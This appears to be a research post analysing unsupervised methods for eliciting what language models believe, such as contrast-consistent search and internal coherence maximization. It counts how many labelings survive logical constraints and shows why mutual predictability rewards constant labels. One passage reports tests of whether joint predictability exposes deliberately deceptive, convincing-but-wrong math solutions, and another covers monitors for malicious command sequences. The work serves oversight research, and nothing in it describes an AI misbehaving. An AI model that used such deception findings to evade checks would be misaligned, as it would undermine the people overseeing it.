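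One of their examples has the events "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". If every event is either certain or impossible, the only coherent probabilities are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). These are the four labelings of A, B and "A and B" in the table above. Other coherent probabilities are weighted averages of these four.

Adding the conjunction lets the objective distinguish many probes from their reversals. Suppose that it is warm and not rainy, so the correct values for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are (1,0,0). A reversed probe gives (0,1,1). The nearest coherent probabilities are (½, 1, ½), so the incoherence by the measure above is 2 × (¼ + 0 + ¼) = 1, compared with 0 for the correct probe. With intermediate probabilities, a probe and its reversal can both be coherent only if the probe gives all three statements the same probability. For the probe to be coherent, it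 must make "warm and rainy" no more likely than either part, and for the reversal to be coherent, the original probe must also make it no less likely than either part.

The objective would still allow (0,1,0), which mislabels both basic events but labels their conjunction correctly. A simple probe may be less likely to learn that pattern than an exact reversal, because it would have to treat basic and compound statements differently. This is a reason to expect the extra events to help, but it does not prove that they would.

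Hess and Levine's broader reason for adding events is that a model's beliefs should show up as functions of its internal state that obey the laws of probability. They note that the second term of the CCS objective, which rewards confidence, has no obvious counterpart for more than two events, and they suggest several replacements.

The paper does not test the proposal on a language model. Its only experiment combines two simple methods for guessing a missing letter in a word, one based on the letters before it and the other on the letters after it. On five-letter words from a list of 10,000 common words, the combined predictions ranked the correct letter first about a third of the time. The experiment tests how well the mathematics merges conflicting predictions, but not whether training on related events would give a probe the right direction.

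## How many labelings satisfy a given set of constraints?

ICM subtracts a penalty for each contradiction, so every labeling that satisfies the constraints gets the same perfect score for logical consistency, whether it is right about every statement, half of them or none. A search for consistency alone can stop at the first such labeling it finds. How much we can learn from that labeling depends on how many others also satisfy the constraints.

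Suppose a dataset consists of p negation pairs that share no statements, with no other constraints. Each pair can be labeled True–False or False–True independently of the others, so 2ᵖ labelings satisfy the constraints. The four-statement example has two pairs, so it has four such labelings. If the 2,048 statements in the Alpaca training set form 1,024 complete pairs, the number of such labelings has 309 digits.

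We can turn any of these labelings into any other by reversing some of the pairs. The global flip, which reverses all of them, is only one of 2ᵖ − 1 such reversals. A trusted label for one Alpaca statement would rule out the flip of the correct labeling but leave 2¹⁰²³ labelings.

Most of the labelings that satisfy the constraints are about as accurate as guessing. If we pick one at random, the number of pairs it labels correctly has the same distribution as the number of heads in 1,024 coin tosses. About 99.9% of these labelings label between 45% and 55% of the statements correctly.

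### Equal and opposite links

Constraints that connect different pairs lower the count. To see by how much, draw each statement as a point, and join two points with an *equal link* if their labels must match or an *opposite link* if they must differ. A *connected component* consists of a point, every point we can reach from it by following links, and all the links between these points. A statement with no links is a component by itself.

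If there are c components, exactly 2ᶜ labelings satisfy the constraints, provided that every cycle has an even number of opposite links. A cycle is a chain of links that returns to its starting point. The label changes at each opposite link, so an odd number of them would give the starting point two different labels.

The proof fixes one label per component and works outward:

1. Choose one statement in each component and give it either label. There are 2ᶜ ways to do this.
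2. Follow links to statements that have no label yet, and give each one the label that its link requires. This reaches every statement and never leaves a choice, so each set of starting labels leads to at most one surviving labeling.
3. Check the links that step 2 did not use. Each one forms a cycle with links that step 2 did use. Since that cycle has an even number of opposite links, the labels already satisfy the unused link.

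Graph theorists have known the result behind this proof for decades. Harary (1954), in *On the notion of balance of a signed graph*, studied networks whose links are positive or negative. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, used them to generalize a psychological theory of likes and dislikes. They call a network *balanced* if every cycle has an even number of negative links. Their structure theorem is that a network is balanced exactly when its points can be split into two subsets, with positive links only within subsets and negative links only between them. In a group of people the subsets are two cliques, and in a dataset they are the statements labeled True and those labeled False.

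Zaslavsky (2013), in *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs*, adds that the split is unique if and only if the network is connected. The split does not determine which side is True, so each connected component doubles the number of labelings. Zaslavsky also notes that Dénes Kőnig proved an equivalent theorem years before Harary, without the idea of multiplying signs along a cycle.

One of the two subsets may be empty. Cartwright and Harary give the example of a connected network with only positive links. For labels, this means that only all-true and all-false satisfy the constraints. An opposite link rules out both, but whether a link is equal or opposite depends on how the statements are worded. Replacing a statement with its negation turns each of its equal links into an opposite link and vice versa. Zaslavsky's *switching lemma* implies that in any balanced network we can choose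 a set of statements to negate so that every link becomes an equal link. In a connected dataset, the two labelings that satisfy the constraints then become the constant ones. We lose no information, because we know which statements we negated.

### Which extra links reduce the count

An extra link has one of three effects:

- If it joins two components, it halves the number of surviving labelings.
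- If it joins two statements in the same component and agrees with the existing links, it is redundant.
- If it joins two statements in the same component and disagrees with the existing links, no labeling survives.

*Switching reconstruction of signed graphs* (2026) gives a quick test for whether a proposed link within a component agrees with the existing ones. In a connected balanced network, two points are on the same side exactly when a path between them has an even number of negative links, and every path gives the same answer. We can therefore check a proposed link between two statements by counting the opposite links on any existing path between them.

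In the four-statement example, x₁ and x₂ compare lying with honesty in opposite orders, and x₃ and x₄ do the same for hacking unit tests and writing correct code.

| Links | Components | Surviving labelings |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ opposite x₂, x₃ opposite x₄ | 2 | 4 |
| the same, plus x₂ equal x₄ | 1 | 2 |
| the same, plus x₂ equal x₄ and x₁ equal x₃ | 1 | 2 |
| the same, plus x₂ equal x₄ and x₁ equal x₄ | 1, with a contradiction | 0 |

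Joining 1,024 separate pairs into a single component takes at least 1,023 extra links. Two labelings would then remain, and no further link could rule out just one of them, because equal and opposite links are flip-closed (they still hold when every label is reversed). One trusted label would determine which of the two is correct. Without the extra links, we would need 1,024 trusted labels, one for each pair.

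### Parity equations

Equal and opposite links are special cases of *parity equations*, which specify whether the number of true statements in a group is odd or even. With 1 for True, 0 for False and ⊕ for XOR, an equal link is x ⊕ y = 0 and an opposite link is x ⊕ y = 1. A parity equation can have more than two labels. For example, if z is the statement "exactly one of A and B is true", then z ⊕ A ⊕ B = 0.

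The *rank* of a system of parity equations is the number left after we discard, one at a time, equations that are sums of the others. If a consistent system on n statements has rank r, exactly 2ⁿ⁻ʳ labelings satisfy it. This is because we can use each of the r remaining equations in turn to express one label in terms of the others, then substitute the result into the rest. That determines r labels once we have chosen the other n − r, which we can do freely. For equal and opposite links, the rank is n − c, which gives 2ᶜ again.

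Suppose the six statements are A, B, z and their negations, where z is true when exactly one of A and B is true. They have four independent equations, one for z and three for the negation pairs. The rank is 4, so 2⁶⁻⁴ = 4 labelings satisfy them. Adding the rule "A is true when exactly one of B and z is true, and false otherwise" doesn't change the count, because that rule is equivalent to the equation for z.

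A global flip adds 1 to every label, which changes the parity of an equation's total only if the equation has an odd number of labels. If every equation has an even number of labels, flipping a labeling that satisfies them all gives another that does too. If any equation has an odd number, flipping a satisfying labeling always violates that equation. The equation for z has three labels, so a labeling and its flip can't both satisfy it. The rule "A and B agree exactly when C and D agree" has four, so it preserves the symmetry, and 8 of the 16 possible labelings satisfy it.

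Constraints that rule out the global flip can still allow many smaller flips. Reversing a set of labels preserves consistency exactly when each equation includes an even number of labels from that set. In the six-statement system, we can reverse A, z and their negations while leaving B and its negation unchanged. In general, there are 2ⁿ⁻ʳ − 1 ways to reverse some of the labels and stay consistent, which may or may not include the global flip.

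### Three questions with four candidate answers each

Mutual exclusion and exactly-one constraints are not parity equations, so the number of labelings that satisfy them need not be a power of two. If the groups do not overlap, we can still count the labelings easily by multiplying the number of permitted combinations in each group.

Three questions with four candidate answers each give 12 statements, each claiming that a particular candidate is the right answer. Each statement can be labeled true or false, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 labelings.

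| Constraint on each question's four answers | Combinations per question | Surviving labelings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4,096 |
| At-least-one | 15 | 3,375 |
| Not-all-equal | 14 | 2,744 |
| Mutual exclusion | 5 | 125 |
| Exactly-one | 4 | 64 |

The number of labelings a constraint removes does not determine whether it removes the constant ones. Not-all-equal forbids both constant labelings but leaves two-thirds of the total. Mutual exclusion removes about 97% of the labelings but allows the all-false one.

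Mutual exclusion becomes exactly-one when we add the rule that at least one candidate is right. Adding this rule to one question at a time reduces the count from 125 to 100, then 80, then 64. Once every question has an exactly-one constraint, a rule such as "at most two of these four answers are right" is redundant. A rule that connects two questions can still reduce the count. For example, the rule "if the second candidate is right for question one, the third is right for question two" removes three of the 16 combinations for those two questions, leaving 13 × 4 = 52 labelings.

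Of the 64 labelings that satisfy the exactly-one constraints, one is right about all three questions, nine about two, 27 about one, and 27 about none. The last 27 still label half of the statements correctly, because marking a wrong candidate as true mislabels only that candidate and the right one, out of four.

Accuracy per statement can be misleading. A labeling picked at random from the 64 has an expected accuracy of 62.5% and marks the right answer true for a quarter of the questions on average. One picked from the 125 has a higher expected accuracy, 65%, but marks the right answer true for only a fifth of the questions on average. Its expected accuracy is higher because it sometimes labels all four candidates for a question false, which gets only one statement wrong.

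### Every possible state of the world survives

Claims are *logically independent* if every combination of truth values for them is possible. If a dataset contains m such claims, at least 2ᵐ labelings satisfy all the logical constraints, no matter how many other statements we add.

A constraint that follows from logic holds in every possible state of the world, so labeling every statement by its truth value in any one possible state satisfies all the logical constraints. The m claims can be true or false in 2ᵐ combinations, and each combination occurs in some possible state. States with different combinations give different labelings, so at least 2ᵐ labelings satisfy the constraints.

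Adding compound statements cannot reduce the count below this limit. In the earlier example of A, B and "A and B", adding "A or B" or any number of more complex compounds of A and B would still leave four labelings, because the labels of A and B determine all the others.

An incomplete set of constraints can leave more labelings than logic allows. If ICM imposed only the implications from "A and B" to A and to B, five labelings of these three statements would survive, where logic allows four. For ten separate conjunctions, the counts are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) and 4¹⁰ (about 1.0 million). Better logical checking could remove the extra labelings, but not the 4¹⁰ that are logically consistent.

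Fewer labelings are possible when claims depend on each other. Ten responses to one request give 45 comparisons, which can be labeled in about 35 trillion ways. If there are no ties, transitivity reduces this to the 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. It removes only inconsistent labelings, so every ranking still satisfies the constraint.

A constraint that brings the count below the limit must exclude something that could have been true, and so adds a fact. If the four candidate answers to each of the three questions are different numbers, it follows from arithmetic that at most one answer per question is right, which leaves the 125 labelings. Reducing the count to 64 requires the further premise that each question's right answer is among its candidates, which does not follow from the meaning of the statements. The link between x₂ and x₄ is also a factual premise, because honesty could be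 more harmless than lying even if correct code were no more harmless than hacked tests.

Adding factual premises is risky because a false one excludes the correct labeling, which a purely logical constraint can never do.

### Arbitrary features and the CCS objective

CCS works with probabilities instead of labels, but its objective leaves the same freedom. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in two theorems. They start from an arbitrary feature h, which assigns 0 or 1 to each question and need not have anything to do with the answer. For example, h could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest.

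Their first theorem uses h to construct a probe with a perfect score. For each question, the probe assigns probability h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. These probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. For N different questions there are 2ᴺ choices of h, which is also the number of surviving labelings of N separate negation pairs.

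An actual CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because it ends in a sigmoid, whose values lie strictly between them. The second theorem covers probes with intermediate values. For any probe and any desired set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. It replaces both of the original's probabilities with 1 minus their values wherever the original's answer differs from the desired one.

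The second theorem needs a small correction to the CCS objective. The original confidence term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. Replacing each probability with its complement gives 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves the consistency term at 0.01 but lowers the confidence term to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of four values, the two probabilities and their complements, which makes the confidence term 0.01 in both cases. The asymmetry they remove is unrelated to truth, so it would not help find the right answers.

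Both theorems assume that the probe can treat each question separately. But CCS uses a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by a fixed set of weights, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems do not show that CCS would learn the arbitrary probes, or even that a linear probe could express them.

A linear CCS probe cannot answer "yes" to every training question, although the first theorem allows it. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that the probe classifies each question using only the difference between its "Yes" and "No" activations. The answer depends on whether a weighted sum of that difference is positive or negative. Before training, CCS subtracts the average from the "Yes" activations and, separately, from the "No" activations, so the differences add up to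 zero over the training questions. The weighted sums then also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

Other linear relations among the differences exclude other patterns of answers in the same way, and such relations must exist when there are more questions than activation dimensions. Which patterns they exclude depends on how the model represents the questions. If they exclude a pattern, they also exclude its reversal, because changing the sign of every weight reverses every answer.

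A linear probe can follow an unrelated feature only if the activations have a direction that represents the XOR of that feature with the final word, "Yes" or "No". Following truth requires the same kind of direction, because whether "Yes" is the right ending depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that what CCS finds depends on which feature is most prominent, and in their experiments the probes sometimes followed irrelevant words that the researchers had inserted.

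One possible defense of CCS, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns and disagree with, is that few features in a real model behave like truth, so a person could list them and pick the right one. Language models represent many features, and representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet. These beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

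They expect the same problem for methods that check more kinds of consistency. Hess and Levine's proposed objective, for example, adds conjunctions and other related events. Any labeling of logically independent basic statements is coherent if the compounds are labeled to match, so the possible-worlds limit applies to this objective too, unless the probe's form or the model's activations exclude some of those labelings.

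### When the links contradict one another

In the cases so far, at least one labeling has satisfied every constraint, but there may be none when the links come from fallible measurements or a model's judgments. *On singular signed graphs with nullspace spanned by a full vector* (2020) includes a count that shows how easily this can happen. A connected network of n points and m links has 2ᵐ possible patterns of positive and negative signs, which fall into classes of 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns each, and exactly one class is balanced. If we chose the signs at random, the chance that some labeling satisfies every link would be 1 in 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹. For 12 points and 22 links, that is 1 in 2,048.

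*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) describes a small case with three laboratories, A, B and C. The laboratories repeat some of one another's experiments, and the true direction of each repeated effect is the same in both laboratories. A copying accident may have reversed all the signs in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. A and B report the same direction on one experiment, so either both sets of records are reversed or neither is. B and C also agree on a second experiment, but A and C disagree on a third.

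The first two results imply that A and C have the same status, but the third implies that they differ. No assignment satisfies all three, so the aim becomes satisfying as many as possible.

| Laboratories with reversed records | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| none, or all three | 2 of 3 |
| only A, or only B and C | 2 of 3 |
| only C, or only A and B | 2 of 3 |
| only B, or only A and C | 0 of 3 |

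Six of the eight assignments tie for the best score. Without the contradiction, only two would be best. We could give up any one of the three links, and each choice leaves a chain with two consistent assignments. Similarly, a contradictory cycle of k links has 2k best assignments, so we learn less from a longer cycle about which link is wrong.

We can measure contradiction in a network by the smallest number of links whose signs we must change to make it balanced. *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) calls this the *line index of imbalance*. It is 1 for the three laboratories. It also equals the smallest number of links that a labeling can violate. If ICM's constraints conflicted, its penalty would push the search toward this minimum. Computing the index is NP-hard in general.

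Redundant links help when a link is wrong. Suppose each pair among four statements is joined by an equal or opposite link, six in total, and one link is wrong. Three correct links can be enough to narrow the labelings to two, which makes the other three redundant. The correct labeling and its flip violate only the wrong link, while every other labeling violates at least two links. The extra links therefore make it possible to identify the error, but not to tell which of the two labelings is correct.

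Zeevi and colleagues built a larger version for their experiment, with 12 laboratories and 22 relations between them. With only those relations, every assignment would tie with its reversal, so they also revealed whether two of the laboratories' records were reversed, which brought the total to 24 constraints. They chose each case so that exactly one assignment satisfied 23 constraints, exactly one satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21. There were only 4,096 assignments, so they could check all of them.

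They then gave 48 of these cases to language models. When they stated the constraints directly, Claude Opus 5 found the best assignment in 46 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 43. They also presented the same constraints as scientific reports, worded so that the second-best assignment fitted expected biology better. With these reports, Claude Opus 5 found the best assignment in only 13 cases and chose the second-best in 34. When they reworded the reports to remove the biological preference, it found the best assignment in 38 cases and chose the second-best in one. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best assignment in 31 cases with the first wording and 37 with the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

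Zeevi and colleagues used synthetic reports and saw only the models' final answers, so they could not tell whether a model had missed some relations between reports or had recognized them and still chosen the more biologically plausible answer. They also do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always more scientifically correct. The assignment that satisfied 22 constraints could be the true one if the biological expectation were sound and at least two of the reports were mistaken.

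## Why does mutual predictability alone reward constant labels?

Logical consistency cannot distinguish between the remaining labelings, so ICM relies on mutual predictability to choose among them. But labels are easiest to predict from one another when they are all the same.

### The formula

Wen and colleagues define the mutual predictability of a labeled dataset D as

P_θ(D) = Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D ∖ {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}).

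Here xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. D contains all the statement–label pairs, and D ∖ {(xᵢ, yᵢ)} is the same set without the i-th pair. θ stands for the pretrained model's parameters, and the vertical bar means "given". Each term is the log-probability of one label given all the others. A log-probability is never above zero, so the highest possible score is 0.

To score a statement's label, ICM puts the other statement-label pairs into the prompt as in-context examples. Each example consists of a statement, the words "I think this Claim is" and a label. The prompt ends with the statement being scored and the same words, and ICM records the probability that the model gives that statement's label as the next word. It repeats this for every statement.

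Each label is the target in one term and part of the prompt in all the others. In a dataset of 100 statements, changing one label changes its own term and the prompts for the other 99.

In-context examples have to fit in one prompt, which is impractical when each takes thousands of tokens. The variant of ICM for larger datasets therefore fine-tunes the model on all but one part of the data, then uses the fine-tuned model to predict the labels in the remaining part. Constant labels should score well here too, because a model fine-tuned only on True labels will tend to answer "True".

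### Recognizable concepts and frequent labels

A labeling can score well because it follows a concept the model recognizes. Suppose the labels on a set of math solutions match their correctness. A model that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can infer from the labeled examples that True means "correct" and predict a missing label confidently.

The model also has to connect the concept with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems, counting the one that contained the word "sun" as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

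A labeling can also score well because one label is very common. After 99 statements labeled True, a model can predict the hundredth label without reading the statement. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every data point the same label can inflate the score.

### A predictor that ignores the statements

To see how much frequency alone can contribute, replace the language model with a predictor that only counts labels. Laplace's rule of succession gives

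P(True | other labels) = (number of other Trues + 1) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of statements, so there are N − 1 other labels. The rule acts as if it had already seen one extra True and one extra False, which keeps it from ever giving a label zero probability. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of a real model. They use natural logs, whose unit is the nat.

| True labels out of 100 | Mutual predictability |
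|---|---|
| 100 | 100·ln(100/101) ≈ −1.0 |
| 99 | −6.6 |
| 90 | −33.5 |
| 75 | −57.2 |
| 50 | 100·ln(50/101) ≈ −70.3 |

An even split gets the worst possible score. About 10²⁹ labelings have 50 Trues, and they all tie, whether they are right about every statement or none.

If a model recognizes a concept and predicts each of its 100 labels with probability 0.9, the labeling scores 100·ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. A constant labeling scores higher, about −1.0 under Laplace's rule. To score higher than the constant labeling, the model would have to predict each of the concept's labels with probability above 100/101, or about 0.990.

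A few bad predictions can make a labeling miss that threshold. If the model gives 99 of the labels a probability of 0.995 and the last one 0.01, the log probabilities sum to −5.1, so the constant labeling still scores higher.

The constant labeling's advantage grows with the dataset. Its score stays at about −1 regardless of dataset size, while a concept predicted at 0.9 loses another 0.105 with each label. On the 2,048 statements in the Alpaca training set, the concept would score −216, and the threshold for matching the constant labeling would rise to 0.9995.

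With this predictor, changing a minority label to match the majority always raises the score. The gain is only 0.02 from 50 Trues to 51, but 5.6 from 99 to 100. ICM proposes the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current ones, and here that is always the majority label. If it starts from 8 random labels, one label is already ahead with 73% probability, and every new proposal then matches it. Even a short search could therefore end up with nearly constant labels.

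### How language models respond to frequent labels

Real models use the content of the statements, but they also respond to how often each label appears. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models the results of biased coin flips. The models broadly updated their predictions as Bayes' rule requires, and most deviations came from poor starting assumptions. Laplace's rule is the Bayesian answer when every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, so it is a reasonable simplification of this behavior.

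*BayesBench* (2026) compared models with the same rule over 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models often moved too far toward 0 or 1. If labels work like coin flips, larger models may favor constant labelings more strongly. A model that never gave True a probability above 0.8, however many Trues it saw, would give the all-true labeling a score of −22.3, which is worse than the score of the concept predicted at 0.9.

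Experiments with real examples are a closer comparison than coin flips, which have no content to read. *BiasICL* (2025) gave vision-language models medical images with diagnoses as examples, and varied how many of the diagnoses were positive. The models' rate of positive predictions rose mostly linearly with the share of positive examples. The two outliers, both on chest X-rays, came from prompts in which every example was positive. Constant labelings produce this kind of prompt, so the trend may not hold for them.

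One proposed explanation is that the model divides a fixed amount of attention among the examples, so a more frequent label gets more in total. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), removing an example with one label shifted attention toward examples with the other label.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is weak. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with eight examples per prompt and found that on most tasks, unequal label frequencies had little effect unless they were extreme. A mild imbalance therefore might not pull a search toward a constant labeling. The result is less reassuring about constant labelings themselves, since they are the most extreme imbalance possible.

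### Joint probability and description length

Qiu and colleagues analyze a related quantity they call *coherence*. We call it the *joint score*, since "coherence" also has a broader meaning. To compute it, we put the statements in any order, predict each label from only the earlier ones, and add up the log-probabilities. For mutual predictability, we instead predict each label from all the others.

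By the chain rule of probability, the joint score is the log of the probability of the whole labeling. The order of the predictions doesn't matter if they all come from a single probability distribution. In-context predictions meet this condition only approximately, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how large the error is.

The joint score also measures how far a labeling can be compressed. An efficient code needs about −log₂ P bits to describe something with probability P. Qiu and colleagues therefore equate maximizing the joint score with finding the labeling that has the shortest description.

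Under Laplace's rule, the probability of the all-true labeling is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100/101 = 1/101.

A constant labeling has a joint score of about −4.6 nats, so 7 bits are enough to describe it. A labeling with 50 Trues scores about −71.4 nats and needs 104 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits needed to write each label as a 0 or 1. The joint score therefore also favors constant labelings under this predictor.

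Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to roughly agree when the earlier labels already contain most of the useful information, so that adding the later ones barely changes a prediction. The measures can disagree when a set of labels is unlikely as a whole but each label strongly implies the others.

For example, suppose a dataset contains 100 statements, half of them true. A model assigns a prior probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that all the labels are True regardless of content. Otherwise, it assigns each label a 0.9 probability of matching the truth.

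| Labeling | Joint score | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| All-true | −13.8 | almost 0 |
| Correct | −10.5 | −10.5 |

The joint score ranks the correct labeling above the all-True one because it includes the all-True labeling's low initial probability, which mutual predictability leaves out. Given 99 True labels, the model assigns a probability near 1 to True for the remaining label, so each label supports the others even though the whole set was initially very unlikely. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity when beliefs are justified by their mutual support.

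The joint score's advantage here depends on dataset size. With 1,000 statements, the correct labeling would score −105, while the all-true labeling would still score −13.8.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove a theorem about choosing labels when some of the correct ones are known. The method chooses the labeling with the highest value of

accuracy on the known labels − √[(−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

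In this formula, P is the probability that a prior assigns to the labeling, N is now the number of known labels, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The prior is a probability distribution over labelings, chosen before looking at the known labels. Longer descriptions get a larger penalty.

The theorem's lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They caution that maximizing a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs with other forms of regularization.

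The assumptions are demanding. The known labels must be for randomly drawn statements, and δ must be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe a typical labeling. The bound is above zero only if N is more than about twice log₂(1/δ), so we would need far more known labels than there are bits in the description. ICM uses no known labels.

From the theorem we can find which prior gives the best bound, but not whether that prior is good enough to exclude constants. If we used Laplace's rule as the prior, the two constant labelings would be the most probable. Suppose that half of 100 statements are true, δ is 0.05, and we draw 100 statements with replacement, along with their correct labels. The all-true labeling matches about half of the draws, so the formula gives it 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19. The correct labeling matches every draw but gets 1 − 1.03 = −0.03.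 With 1,000 draws, the correct labeling would get 0.67 and the all-true labeling 0.40.

Qiu and colleagues say that the prior must make the correct labeling easier to describe than an average labeling drawn from that prior. Laplace's rule fails this test, because a balanced correct labeling takes 103 bits to describe and an average draw takes about 75.

They expect a pretrained model to do better, because most false but coherent sets of answers would contradict what it learned from its training text. This is a plausible argument against elaborate false theories, but a weaker one against constant labels, because a model can also learn from text to continue a repeated pattern.

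Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a search with no known labels works because a prior already trained on correct answers can replace the missing accuracy term, provided the number of unlabeled statements is right. They support this with a heuristic argument, not a proof.

### Over-optimization

Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling* to search for labelings with a high joint score. The method repeatedly picks a statement and draws a new label for it from the model's prediction given all the other labels. Under suitable conditions, the long-run probability of each labeling is proportional to its joint probability raised to a power β. Higher values of β concentrate the search on the highest-scoring labelings.

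Under Laplace's rule with 100 statements, the two constant labelings together make up about 2% of the samples when β is 1 and about 99% when β is 2. Constant labelings can therefore be rare when sampling from a predictor even though optimizing against it usually produces them.

Qiu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on sets of 100 GSM8K questions, for which it wrote full answers instead of True or False labels. In early runs that used only the current answers as context, they sometimes saw *mode collapse*, in which the outputs lose their variety. They reduced it by drawing half of the new answers without relying on the current ones.

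In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The highest accuracy within each run averaged 45.9%, but some of the gap between 35.6% and 45.9% is noise, because picking the best of many rounds favors rounds that scored well by luck. In a later set of runs, average accuracy peaked at 45.7% and ended at 44.9%, so continuing the search after the peak did little harm. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

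Another experiment came closer to a constant labeling. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. Its scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model was describing photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call the setup lightly cherry-picked and say that two others moved in the same direction, but less consistently. The experiment shows that making answers more predictable from one another can make them more uniform.

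They also tested whether joint predictability can expose deception. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored honest GPT-5 solutions to hard math problems and others that GPT-5 had written to be convincing but wrong. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But when it scored solutions to related problems together, the honest ones gained more probability than the deceptive ones. Measuring this gain would not help against constant labels, because under Laplace's rule, scoring the labels together raises the total log probability of all-true labels by 64.7 nats and lowers that of balanced labels by 2.1 nats.

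The choice of scoring model also matters. Qiu and colleagues scored answers from eight chatbots with different versions of Qwen3 and checked whether the chatbots people rated more highly got higher joint scores. As the scoring models grew larger, this relationship strengthened most for versions that had only been pretrained and least for versions tuned for chat. The comparison used popularity ratings and did not check whether each answer was true.

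To limit over-optimization, they suggest stopping early, lowering β or using fewer unlabeled questions. Choosing when to stop requires a way to measure accuracy or another desired property, which may not be available when nobody can check the labels.

### When a real model would not favor a constant

If a model knows the subject well, the correct labels can score higher than constant ones, because the model's knowledge makes wrong labels less predictable. In an all-true labeling, these are the labels on the false statements. To include this effect, let q be the probability that evidence from the statements alone would give the correct label. We then multiply the corresponding odds by the odds from Laplace's rule.

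| Dataset | Value of q above which the correct labeling beats all-true |
|---|---|
| 100 statements, 50 true | 0.935 |
| 100 statements, 90 true | 0.970 |
| 1,000 statements, 500 true | 0.978 |

The first threshold is well below the 0.990 that the concept needed earlier. This calculation assumes that the model keeps using its knowledge when all the examples have the same label. If the examples suggest that the labels are unrelated to the statements, the threshold would move back toward 0.990.

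Balanced data helps because a constant labeling is then wrong on half of the statements, which gives the model more evidence against it. But we cannot check the balance without knowing the labels. Canavan and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often used balanced training sets. In practice the data may be unbalanced, as when most of the code being checked for malicious behavior is harmless.

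One experiment tested several methods on sequences of computer commands, using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe sequences. It measured the chance that a method would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only a method trained on a separate set of easy, labeled examples exceeded 0.75. The experiment included a method related to ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself. It also measured only ranking, so it does not show whether the labels became constant.

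The search may also settle on the correct labels without reaching a constant labeling that scores higher. In the combined predictor with 50 true statements out of 100 and q = 0.9, the correct labeling scores −10.7 and the all-true labeling scores −4.4. Changing any single correct label lowers the score by about 2.2, so a search that accepts only improvements would stay at the correct labeling. ICM sometimes accepts a worse score, but less often as the search goes on. In a test on 128 statements, it needed only two to four iterations per label on average, far too few to explore all the alternatives. Good labels from a run without constraints therefore do not show that those labels had the highest mutual predictability.

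## What does combining the two objectives rule out, and what remains?

ICM combines its two objectives by scoring a labeled dataset D as

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is mutual predictability and I(D) is a penalty for contradictions. I(D) sums over every ordered pair of statements, so it counts each contradictory pair twice, and one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. Each nat of predictability adds α points. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

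The constraints are meant to rule out the constant labelings, so that predictability can then be used to choose a sensible labeling from the rest. Whether they do rule them out depends on how the search enforces the constraints, because a penalty alone can be too weak.

### How the search works

There are far too many labelings to score them all, so ICM uses a search modeled on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

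1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically 8, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick a statement. It may already have a label, so the search can revise earlier choices.
3. Propose the label that the model finds most probable given the other current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions that this label creates.
5. Compute Δ, the change in U. If Δ is positive, keep the new labels. Otherwise, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time.
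6. Return to step 2.

Starting with a few random labels is a compromise between labeling the whole dataset and labeling nothing. When Wen and colleagues began with random labels for the whole dataset, or with the model's answers to each statement in isolation, the search often got trapped in a poor labeling. With no initial labels, the model had too little context to infer the task.

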